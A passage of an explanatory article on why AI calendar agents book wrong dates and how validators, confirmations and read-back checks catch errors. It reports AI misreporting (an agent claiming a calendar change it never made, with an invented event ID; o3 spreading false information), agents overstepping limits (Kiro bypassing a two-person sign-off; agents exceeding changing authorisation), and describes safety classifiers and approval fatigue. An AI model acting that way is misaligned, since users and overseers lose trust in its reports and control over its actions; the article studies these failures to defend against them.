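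One apparent time-zone error may not be the agents' fault. In the staff's account of the first event, Gemini checks the time zone on the day and gets "PST", Pacific Standard Time. San Francisco is on daylight time in June, so an event at 7 pm PST would start at 8 pm local time. But the staff also use "PST" for the Village's own summer timetable, as many Americans do all year, so the label may have come from them. Software that took it literally would be an hour off, even though a person would understand what was meant.

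### What stronger models have changed

Tekofsky's comparison of early and late 2025 models shows a clear improvement. o3 made up a phone and a budget, and often abandoned its goal to work on spreadsheets. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had done none of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped and published a plea for help, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks.

The comparison has limits, some of which Tekofsky points out. The Village runs one copy of each model with one memory, so a habit may come from the model or from something it once wrote in that memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have blamed fewer websites if it had restarted with an empty memory. The models also had different amounts of time to make mistakes. o3 was in the Village from April to November 2025, when the staff removed it because it kept spreading false information to the others. GPT-5.2 had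 been there for less than two months when the year ended.

By late 2026, agents in the Village were correcting one another much more often, sometimes within minutes. In the case of DeepSeek-V3.2's missing comments, Opus 4.8 looked for the comments themselves instead of accepting the report. The same kind of check would have ended the search for the 93 contacts on the first day. Agents can still miss a fault if they all check a colleague's work the same way. Four agents ran a program that Claude Opus 5 had written to check a mathematical result, and they found nothing wrong. Two agents then read the code and found two defects.

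Some of the old mistakes persist. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept describing other agents' work from memory, and it warned them about this habit: "Every sentence read to me exactly like something I had verified." GPT-5.6 Sol sold one of its bets at a loss because it had checked the wrong deadline. An agent working alone in someone's account has no colleague to notice such mistakes, so the software around it or the account's owner has to catch them.

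## Checks that software makes before an action goes through

Ordinary code is more reliable than a language model at date arithmetic, so a developer can let code compute the dates and inspect each entry before the calendar service receives it. Take the earlier request again: at 21:30 on Friday 30 October 2026, a user in New York asks for a call with Dana next Tuesday at 3 pm. A careful booking could go like this:

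1. The software takes the time from a trusted clock and converts it to the user's time zone.
2. The model breaks the request into fields: next Tuesday, 15:00, half an hour, `America/New_York`, Dana's address and the user's work calendar. It doesn't write a timestamp.
3. A date library finds the Tuesday, looks up New York's offset for that afternoon and returns `2026-11-03T15:00:00-05:00`.
4. The software reads the live calendar for that afternoon.
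5. Validators, which are fixed rules in ordinary code, check the finished tool call.
6. The software sends the call to the calendar service, returns an error to the model, or asks the user.

The model never writes a year or an offset here, so it can't get them wrong, though a faulty clock could still cause errors. The note that removed the error about past appointments worked similarly, because code had already compared the dates.

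Lui's *Why AI Agents Fail at Scheduling (And How to Fix It)* describes Temporal Cortex, a commercial version of this design. If someone writes "next Tuesday at 2pm" on Friday 13 March 2026, its date tool returns 17 March at 14:00 with New York's UTC offset and writes the date out in words. Another tool works out the dates of repeating events, so that a clash with a weekly meeting shows up. The booking tool locks the slot because two agents checking at the same moment could both find it free.

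The vendor is the only source for these claimed benefits. Lui cites poor benchmark scores for models working without the product, but he doesn't compare bookings made with and without it. The 9,000 tests he mentions cover the code for repeating events. Code also can't tell which date a person means by "next Tuesday". Lui gives 24 March as a wrong guess that a model might make, but some people would mean that date, and the tool would always book the 17th for them.

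### The rules and what they catch

In many agents the model still writes the timestamp, and the validators have to catch its mistakes. This pseudocode compares such a call with the clock, the live calendar and the user's request:

```
now = trusted_clock()

if zone not in time_zone_database:            error
if offset(start) != offset_in(zone, start):   error
if start <= now:                              error
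if end <= start:                              error
if weekday(start, zone) != request.weekday:   error
if start > now + one_year:                    ask_user
if overlaps(start, end, live_calendar):       ask_user
if calendar != request.calendar:              error
if guests != request.guests:                  error
otherwise:                                    execute
```

The table shows the results of applying the rules for past times, weekdays and offsets to the wrong entries from the New York example, the entry that results from correcting only the year, and a call in the wrong week.

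| Wrong entry, in New York time | Start later than now | Weekday as requested | Offset right for the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 November 2025, 15:00 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Monday 3 November 2025, 15:00 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Tuesday 3 November 2026, 14:00 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wednesday 4 November 2026, 15:00 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Tuesday 10 November 2026, 15:00 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

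The past-time rule catches both entries from 2025, while the weekday rule catches only the Monday. Neither catches the call that is an hour early. To find that error, the software has to look up New York's UTC offset for 3 November and compare it with the offset in the call.

An agent can send `America/New_York` with the wrong offset, so requiring a time-zone name is not enough. Google's *Events*, the reference page for creating calendar entries, has no rule for calls where the name and offset conflict. A tool can avoid the conflict by not accepting an offset from the model.

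The weekday rule works only if the requested weekday comes from the user's words. If the model writes 3 November 2025 and then fills in "Monday" to match, the rule compares two of the model's own outputs, which agree even if the date is wrong. If the user asks only for "3 November", there is no requested weekday to check.

An agent that has the wrong year usually enters it in both the start and end dates, so the entry passes the rule that the end must come after the start. That rule catches an agent that corrects only one of the dates. The one-year limit catches a year that is far too late, such as 2062 instead of 2026.

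Google's keyword `primary` stands for the main calendar of whoever is logged in. If a clinic's receptionist agent runs under its developer's login, `primary` means the developer's calendar. To apply the calendar rule correctly, the validator should look up which calendar `primary` means before comparing it with the requested one.

### What calendar services check themselves

Google Calendar seems to accept events that start in the past, so a separate rule against past times would not be redundant. Google's reference page contains no rule that an event must start in the future, and the error list in Google's *Handle API errors* has an entry for an empty time range but none for a past start. Documentation can omit a rule that the service enforces, but the booking that Vapi's customer found in Google Calendar, dated two years in the past, suggests that this rule doesn't exist. Accepting past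 entries is useful because people record meetings after the fact and move old calendars from one program to another.

Google seems to check that an event ends after it starts. Loll (2016), in *Trouble creating new non all day events*, reports that a script copying events from a spreadsheet produced the error "Event start time must be before event end time".

Calendly, a booking service, has rejected past times in at least one part of its software, but without a useful explanation. According to *event_type_available_times fails if start_time is in the past* (2024), a developer who searched for free slots using a start time in the past received only the message "The supplied parameters are invalid" and spent an hour finding the cause. A Calendly employee later promised to improve the message and the documentation. A clear refusal would have helped the GoHighLevel agent, which also searched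 for slots in the past.

Google offers two other checks that a developer can turn on. The first guards against duplicate events. The software chooses an event's identifier, and if the agent misses the result of a call and repeats it with the same identifier, Google can reject the duplicate. Google doesn't guarantee that it will detect every duplicate immediately. The second check guards against changes based on an outdated copy of an event. The software sends the version label it received when it read the event. If someone has edited the event since then, the label no longer matches and Google refuses the change.

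### False alarms

A consultant may want to add yesterday's call with Dana to the calendar for billing, but the rule against creating events in the past would block it. The developer can provide a separate tool for logging past events. An agent that mistakes the current date for one in October 2025 will treat 4 November 2025 as a future date even after it has passed, so it has no reason to choose the logging tool. After a rejection, it might switch to that tool to get the entry through, so the software should ask the user before accepting the entry.

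Google stores a repeating event with the start time of its first occurrence. A strict rule against past start times would therefore block any change to a weekly call that began in January, even to its guest list. The validator should use the date library to work out the later dates and check that at least one is in the future. An all-day event for today starts at midnight, which has already passed, so the rule should compare all-day events by date. If the user wants a call to start immediately, the rule should allow a few minutes' tolerance.

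Travel can make a correct weekday look wrong. If a New Yorker visiting Tokyo asks for a breakfast booking at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 3 November, that time is 7 p.m. on Monday in New York, so a validator that works out the weekday in the user's home time zone will reject the booking. The validator should use the time zone where the event takes place. If the user's phone and calendar are set to different zones, the software should ask which one the user means.

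When a booking clashes with another event or is far in the future, it is better for the software to ask the user about it than to refuse it. People sometimes double-book on purpose, and a wedding venue may need booking 18 months ahead. Google Calendar also lets users mark an event as not blocking time. A clash check that ignores this setting may refuse every meeting on a given day because of a colleague's all-day birthday event.

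*When Your AI Agent Hallucinates Calendar Facts* describes a validator that the nonprofit Quietly Working Foundation built in 2026, after its agent drafted an email with the right date for a meeting but the wrong weekday. The validator searches the text that Claude Code is about to write for a weekday within 200 characters of a date. If the weekday doesn't match the date, it blocks the action and returns the correct weekday. Even a sensible rule like this can easily misfire.

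The foundation reports that all 16 of its tests passed and that the check has had no false alarms in use. But it also reports that the check blocked several drafts of the article describing it and commands containing deliberately wrong test data. The check did catch a real mistake, a wrong weekday in the foundation's test data.

The claim of no false alarms is hard to rely on because the published code compares every weekday with every date within 200 characters. "Tuesday, June 2, 2026 or Wednesday, June 3, 2026" is correct, but the code blocks it because it also compares Tuesday with June 3. It could keep blocking the job applicant's email with five interview times even after someone had corrected all five weekdays. Comparing each weekday only with the nearest date would avoid most of these false alarms. The check also misses dates without a year, and it doesn't cover calendar tools because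 it inspects only file changes and typed commands.

### Measured effects of rule checks

Several of the studies described here measured what happens when code checks an agent's actions against fixed rules, but none tested these calendar rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, take a set action or have the model reconsider. In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules reduced completed dangerous tasks to zero in all ten hazard categories, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers also report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs lasting about 10 to 25 seconds.

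These results show that rules can stop the hazards they were written for. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers that appeared in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they were sometimes too broad. When asked to prevent harmful spills, it banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on the airline part of τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under written company rules. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed call, even one the rules forbid, much like a calendar that accepts past entries. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

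The researchers added four checks that ran before the tools did. Each check read the database and either allowed the call or rejected it with a reason. Over 250 runs, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 runs on the same tasks, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked a call, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

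Most of the improvement came from one check. The researchers counted a block as correct if the reference solution to the task also avoided the blocked call.

| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Keep baggage changes within the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

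The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was ordinary code that gave the same result every time, which made its mistakes consistent but didn't prevent them. A developer who adds a past-time or clash rule should examine the calls it blocks in the same way before trusting the rule.

In one task, the simulated customer gave a false timestamp to make a booking seem eligible for cancellation. Because the cancellation check used the time stored in the database, agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

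A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the checks, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, and the plausible range for the gain is from almost nothing to 21 points. They also wrote the checks for the same rules and tasks they tested them on. And they didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have produced some of the gain without any new code.

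The checks did not help in the benchmark's online shop, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be chance, and a faulty check that blocked corrected retries explains much of it. For calendars, this suggests adding rules where the service accepts bad entries and leaving out rules the service already enforces.

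In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found no such gain across the airline, the shop and a phone company. They tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without checks, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. With checks they carried out none, but overall success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. The 33 calls occurred in only 28 of 1,390 runs, so preventing them could help few tasks succeed, while every wrongly blocked call or failed recovery could make a task fail.

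If a check itself breaks down, Reddy and colleagues let the call through, whereas Sankar and colleagues refuse any call with missing evidence. Refusing is safer for a calendar entry that sends invitations, because a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong invitation. For example, if the software can't read the live calendar, it shouldn't assume that the slot is free.

### Error messages that help the model correct itself

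When software blocks a call, the model may repeat its mistake unless it is told the reason. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The standard machine-readable description of the tool's fields can specify a date's format, such as two digits for the day, but can't rule out dates that have passed. The model therefore learns this rule only from the error message, which might never reach it under the earlier version of the Model Context Protocol. The proposal reports that Cursor typically sent a 2024 date three times in a row without learning what was wrong.

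The Model Context Protocol has since adopted the proposal. Its *Tools* (2026) requires tool providers to check all inputs and recommends that the agent's software pass input errors to the model. The sample error message includes the current date and the rule that the departure date must be in the future. A tool can also pause and request more information from the user, which is useful when there is a clash or a distant date.

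If the error message includes the current date, an agent with the wrong year can correct it. In the proposal's example, the model changes 12 December 2024 to 12 December 2025 and the request succeeds. But changing only the year would put Dana's call on a Wednesday instead of a Tuesday. A better message would be: "The start is in the past. Today is Friday 30 October 2026. Next Tuesday is 3 November 2026." Writing the month as a word also avoids the ambiguity of 09/10, which can mean 9 October or September 10.

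The proposal's sample code may cause the tool to wrongly refuse every flight leaving today. It compares the departure date with the current time, and code that reads dates commonly sets the time to midnight, which will already have passed.

Sankar and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell agents why a call was blocked. The software told some agents only that it had not carried out the call. It also told others which rule the call broke and gave them a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

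Explaining why an action was blocked reduced pointless retries but rarely led to a successful correction. Some of the blocked actions had no acceptable version, so they could not all be corrected. Wrong dates may be easier to correct than most of these errors, because the message can contain the correct date.

Code can sometimes correct a blocked action itself. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, and a program found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. They ran it only afterwards, so no agent used the corrections. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method, a case where the rules left little choice. A blocked booking usually has many permitted alternatives, since nearly every free hour next week would pass the check, so the software should compute the date again from the user's request instead of choosing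 the nearest permitted value.

### A plausible entry can still be wrong

A validator tests only whether an entry is plausible, so it can accept one the user didn't mean. If the slot is free, Tuesday 10 November at 15:00 passes every rule in the pseudocode, even if the user meant the 3rd. So does 03:00 on the right Tuesday. The developer could forbid bookings at night, but that would also block a call to Sydney at 21:00.

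The values described as the user's request can also be wrong, because the model extracts them from the conversation. If the user knows two people called Dana and the model picks the wrong one, the request and the tool call will both contain the wrong Dana's address, so the guest rule will find a match. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that applies security rules to agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

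*PolicyGuard* (2026) instead has a second language model compare each write action with the conversation. This model could detect that the user had been talking about Dana in accounts, which no date rule can do. But it could also misread "next Tuesday" just as the first model might, so it can't replace the rules that code can check exactly.

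## Asking the user to confirm

A call booked for Tuesday 10 November can pass every automatic check even though the user meant the 3rd. Only the user can say which date was intended, so the software has to ask. It can ask a clarifying question, such as "Which Dana?", before it prepares the tool call. Or it can ask for confirmation once the tool call is ready, by showing the user the proposed action and waiting for approval before carrying it out.

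### When to ask

An agent should ask when the question is likely to save more than it costs:

chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the user notices it > cost of the interruption

The chance of noticing belongs in the formula because a question that people answer without reading prevents nothing.

Dana's call was requested on Friday 30 October for "next Tuesday". Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one user in 20 means 10 November, a call in the wrong week wastes 60 minutes of the two people's time, and 80% of users would notice a wrong date on the screen. Asking then saves an average of 0.05 × 60 × 0.8 = 2.4 minutes. If reading and answering the question takes half a minute, the agent should ask. If the request were for a private reminder and a mistake wasted only two minutes, asking would save about five seconds, so the agent should create the reminder without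 asking.

An agent is more likely to make a mistake when a request has two plausible readings. The best question then offers both, as in "Tuesday 3 or Tuesday 10 November?", because the user has to read the dates to choose between them. A user can answer yes to "Shall I book it?" without checking the date. The agent shouldn't ask for anything it can look up, such as the time zone in the user's calendar settings.

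An error does more harm when the action is hard to undo or affects other people, who never see the confirmation question. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code work without approving each step. When it reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review before it goes out. An invitation to Dana deserves a similar check before the agent sends it.

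Hard-to-undo actions seem to be rare in general. The software company Cosmic reports that 0.8% of the agent tool calls in an Anthropic study appeared irreversible. Anthropic had to judge each call without seeing how the calls combined into longer tasks. The share is probably much higher for a booking agent, because a calendar may send a message to every guest, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example of an irreversible action.

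A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has made an error. An agent that wrongly assumes the year is 2025 can be confident in a date that is wrong. The software should therefore have fixed rules that always make the agent ask the user before some actions, such as inviting a new guest or deleting an event it didn't create.

### What the user needs to see

Suppose the agent kept the UTC offset from the day of the request and wrote the start of Dana's call as `2026-11-03T15:00:00-04:00`. This is the entry that the calendar will show an hour early, at 14:00. If the software lets the model describe the booking, the model will probably write "a call with Dana next Tuesday at 3 pm", since that was the request, and the user will approve it. The software should instead build the confirmation from the values it is about to send, converted to New York time with the time-zone database:

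```
Create this event and send the invitation?

Call with Dana
Tuesday 3 November 2026, 14:00 to 14:30, New York time
Calendar: Work
Guest: dana@example.com
```

The user asked for 3 pm, so the mistake is now visible. The conversion is essential because software that only copied the digits from the timestamp would display 15:00 and hide the error, as the model's description did.

The confirmation should also include the year, because without it the entry for 4 November 2025 would appear as "Tuesday 4 November", which looks like next week. The weekday helps a user who said "Tuesday" notice a booking for Monday. "New York time" is easier to check than "-05:00", especially for someone who is travelling. The calendar should appear under the name the user gave it, because `primary` could mean the developer's calendar. The confirmation should give guests' full addresses in case the user knows two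 people called Dana.

Addresses are easy to misread, though. The newsletter AI Sprint describes a test in which ChatGPT's agent was supposed to find credit card details in the writer's inbox and email them to the writer. It changed one letter of the address, a G to a Q, and sent the real details to a stranger before the writer could step in. A confirmation showing the full address would have given the writer a chance to stop it, but a single wrong letter is easy to miss. A warning that the user has never written to this address would be more noticeable.

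The approval must also apply to the exact call that the user saw. The simplest way to ensure this is for the software to store the tool call while it waits, then send it unchanged. If it only passes the user's "yes" back to the model, the model has to write the call again and may change a value. If the user takes three hours to answer, the software should read the calendar again before booking, because someone else may have taken the slot.

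### What developers' agents pause for

OpenAI has published the most figures on how often its agents ask for confirmation. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, describes an agent trained to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. For critical actions, such as payments and high-stakes messages, the rate was at least 99.9%. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and directs users to ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

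OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. If an ordinary calendar invitation belongs in the general group, the agent would skip about one in 17 of the confirmations it should request. The 2025 figures count only missed questions, and the 2026 scores appear to do the same, so an agent that asked before every action would get a perfect score. However, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking did measure needless questions, listing "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours.

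GPT-5.5 follows a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to pause. Developers who use the model through the API can write their own policy, so a clinic could tell its agent to confirm every cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of such a policy. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and counted how many ended in an unintended outcome.

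| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's errors, especially with payments, but made little difference to Astra, which made far fewer of these mistakes without it. It removed only about a third of Sol's errors involving unauthorised messages, the category most similar to a mistaken invitation. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often these errors happen in everyday use.

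A written policy also depends on the model to follow it. Software can enforce confirmation without relying on the model by holding every invitation until the user clicks a button, provided the agent has no other way to send one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon agent called Kiro that inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a required sign-off by two people, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

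Anthropic has instead moved towards asking users fewer questions. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would instead send each tool call to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In October, Anthropic said it was extending the default to most Claude apps.

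Google's Gemini app makes calendar changes first and then notifies the user. According to Google, the notification includes an Undo button, and new events go to the user's default calendar unless the user names another one. The app can't invite people to events, which removes one of the main reasons to ask for confirmation, although the newer one-click scheduling in work chats involves attendees. The app can also reschedule an event that already has guests, and Undo can't recall the email they receive. Google's instructions don't include a figure for how often Gemini asks before acting.

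### Approval by habit

The main objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them when they see too many, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate alone proves little, because most of these requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at one point the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

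The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, since they had nothing to lose from a mistake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to promote auto mode. The study also covers only programming commands. A user may find a wrong appointment time easier to recognise than a dangerous command, or may overlook it because nothing about it looks alarming. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with habit.

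If only 13.6% of users notice the wrong date instead of 80%, asking about Dana's call would save about 0.4 minutes on average, less than the half minute it takes to answer. The agent would do better not to ask, even though the chance of an error and the time lost to one are the same as before.

If an agent asks for confirmation too often, users may also turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

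Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the two groups may have had different users and tasks, and because a model graded the harm.

Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents involving AI agents and found some that an approval step would have missed. They cite earlier research in which people assigned to check a system's recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny. But incident reports can't show how often approval works, because a mistake that someone catches in time rarely makes the news.

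### Fewer questions, grouped approval and delays

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to let software handle most actions and ask the user only about the rest. Cursor's agent uses a classifier for actions that its simpler rules don't cover. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can often find another way. The agent interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

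A classifier built to stop destructive commands won't necessarily catch calendar mistakes, because booking Dana for the wrong Tuesday destroys nothing and looks like any other booking. OpenAI tested a similar reviewer for its always-on agents, called dots, on disallowed actions. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. A calendar agent needs questions about the things it is likely to get wrong, such as an ambiguous date, a new guest or a change to someone else's event.

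OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when its monitoring system is running, because monitoring can miss problems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Questions also cause less delay if the agent can keep working while it waits. According to the developer site Tenten, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can ask about a decision and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it may fill routine gaps with reasonable assumptions, but it waits for an answer on consequential choices. A booking agent could prepare the agenda for Dana's call while the user decides between the 3rd and the 10th.

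With grouped approval, the user confirms several actions at once. If an agent is arranging five interviews, the software can list all five with their dates, times and guests, and let the user correct any of them before the invitations go out. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Part of the difference may arise because users can also reject a safe plan to ask for a different approach. Users can miss one bad entry in a long list, so the software should put unusual entries at the top, such as the only interview on a Saturday.

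The approval should cover only the entries on the list. In one of OpenAI's tests, a dot had to complete a series of related tasks, and what the user had authorised often changed between tasks without an explicit announcement. The dot moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. If a user approves five interviews on Monday, the agent shouldn't treat that as permission to invite a sixth candidate on Thursday.

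Instead of asking the user to confirm, the software can delay sending the invitation. It saves the call with Dana in the user's calendar, shows the same details as a confirmation would, and holds Dana's invitation for ten minutes so that the user can undo the booking before it goes out. This saves a busy user time when the booking is correct, but the user can just as easily ignore a wrong one. A delay therefore suits bookings that are probably right and would do little harm if wrong. Before cancelling a medical appointment, it is safer for the software to wait for the user's answer.

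### Do agents ask the right questions?

Digital Watch reports that, in Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it as tasks become more complex. This is encouraging because complex tasks usually leave more room for misunderstanding. But counting questions doesn't show whether the agent needed to ask them, or how often it guessed when it should have asked.

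OpenAI says in its developer guide that Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result. It warns that Astra may therefore stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. This is close to the right test for a calendar agent, but the agent should also consider how serious a mistake would be. The user's answer could change both the week on Dana's invitation and the colour of the event, but only the week is worth interrupting someone to confirm.

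Some benchmarks don't allow the agent to ask questions. The calendar tasks in one public test set for office agents come with instructions that the agent is working in a safe, authorised environment and doesn't need to ask for confirmation. This suits an automated test because no user is there to answer, and a program can check the calendar database afterwards for the expected changes.

One of those tasks asks for a monthly training session on "every first Tuesday" from 4 September 2025, with compulsory attendance. But 4 September 2025 is a Thursday, and the first Tuesday has already passed. The series could start on 7 October, or the user may have mistaken the date or the weekday. The request also gives the time in Eastern Standard Time, although the US east coast is still on daylight time in September. A careful assistant would ask about the start date before inviting anyone. In the test,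 the agent has to guess, and a lucky guess counts as much as a correct interpretation. Another task asks the agent to clear every event from the user's main calendar, which most people would want to confirm in real life.

Such a test can't measure whether the agent recognises ambiguity, whether it asks too often, or whether its confirmation request would let the user spot a mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise agent safety benchmarks for keeping the user's role fixed and not varying what the user knows or when they can step in.

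In OpenAI's tests, testers posing as attackers found weaknesses in how dots sought confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI reports that changes to the confirmation policy mitigated these problems in the scenarios it tested, including ones where the user told a dot never to ask permission. So an agent can still pause when the stakes are high, even if the user has given it a general instruction not to ask.

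A better calendar test would pair each ambiguous request, such as "next Tuesday" said on a Monday, with a clear one, such as "Tuesday 10 November". A simulated user would answer any questions the agent asked. The balanced score that Cheng and colleagues used for repeated lookups would also work here, giving equal weight to asking when the request is ambiguous and going ahead when it is clear.

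## Checking the result, undoing mistakes and measuring what still gets through

A user can approve the right booking and still end up with the wrong entry, because a fault in the tool or the calendar service can change it on the way. Read-back finds such faults by fetching the stored entry after the write action and comparing it with the request. For the call with Dana that the user requested on Friday 30 October 2026, it has four steps:

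1. The software takes the event's identifier from the calendar's reply and uses it to fetch the stored event. If there is no such event, the booking failed.
2. It converts the stored start and end to New York time with the time-zone database.
3. It compares the date, start, length, calendar and guests with the user's request.
4. If everything matches, the agent reports success and gives the stored time. If something differs, the software passes the difference to the agent, which corrects the entry or asks the user.

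Comparing the entry only with the tool call would miss many errors. If the agent kept the old UTC offset, the stored entry matches the call, and only a comparison with the user's request shows that it is an hour early. The tool call still helps locate the fault, because if the call was right and the entry is wrong, the problem is in the tool or the service.

The software should compare the moments that timestamps represent rather than their text, because the same moment can be written correctly in several ways. The check takes one more request to the calendar and a few lines of ordinary code.

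### Four entries at eleven o'clock

In March 2026, an agent added four entries for the same meeting to its user's calendar, all five hours early. *An Agentic Tale* (RockBot, 2026) recounts the incident in the agent's own voice and appeared on the blog of the agent's developer, Rockford Lhotka.

The user had noticed that a product roundtable was still at its old time instead of 4 pm US Central Time. The agent replied that it had deleted the old event and created a new one, and gave a 26-character event identifier. It had not called the calendar tool and had invented the identifier. The user checked the calendar and found no change. Read-back would have exposed this at its first step, because no event had that identifier.

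The agent then actually called the tool, asking for 4 pm on 11 March with the time zone `America/Chicago`. The tool returned 200, the standard web code for success, and the agent said the meeting was scheduled. The user now had two events at 11 am and none at 4 pm. The agent tried again with the same settings, and the user counted three wrong entries, then four.

The agent only then fetched the details of an event it had created. The tool had ignored the time-zone field and stored the 16:00 start as UTC, which was 11:00 in Chicago. The agent worked out that it should send 21:00 instead, but before it could, the user wrote that the tool had a bug and was being fixed.

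Neither validators nor a confirmation screen would have stopped these entries, because the date, hour and time zone in the call were all correct. The error showed only in the stored entry. If the agent had read that entry back after the first real attempt, there would have been one wrong entry to clean up instead of four.

Deletions need the same check. According to the account, the agent removed a wrong event before trying again, yet the number of wrong events kept rising. The deletion may have failed or, like the first change the agent claimed, never happened. To confirm a deletion, the software tries to fetch the event again and checks that it is gone.

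The agent's workaround would have been risky too. Once the developers had repaired the tool, a call for 21:00 in `America/Chicago` would have booked the roundtable for 9 pm. An agent that had saved "add five hours" in its notes would then have entered wrong times.

### Asking the model to check

Telling the model to check every result may not give the same protection. Kraishan (2026) tested such an instruction in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, and it made no measurable difference.

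The experiment used six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking, messaging and similar services. In each faulty run, the software introduced one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. With the others, the call succeeded but the software altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

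The agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of altered results as problems. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the checks on runs without an added fault, partly because the simulated services sometimes produced their own errors. Models that reason before answering noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than related models that don't. They changed their plans more often but did not recover more tasks.

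An agent may be unable to recognise an altered number if it has nothing to compare it with, so these rates don't predict how well a model would compare a calendar entry with a request. Read-back has an exact standard to compare against, and ordinary code can make that comparison every time, so there is little reason to leave it to a model that might not make it.

### How errors surface

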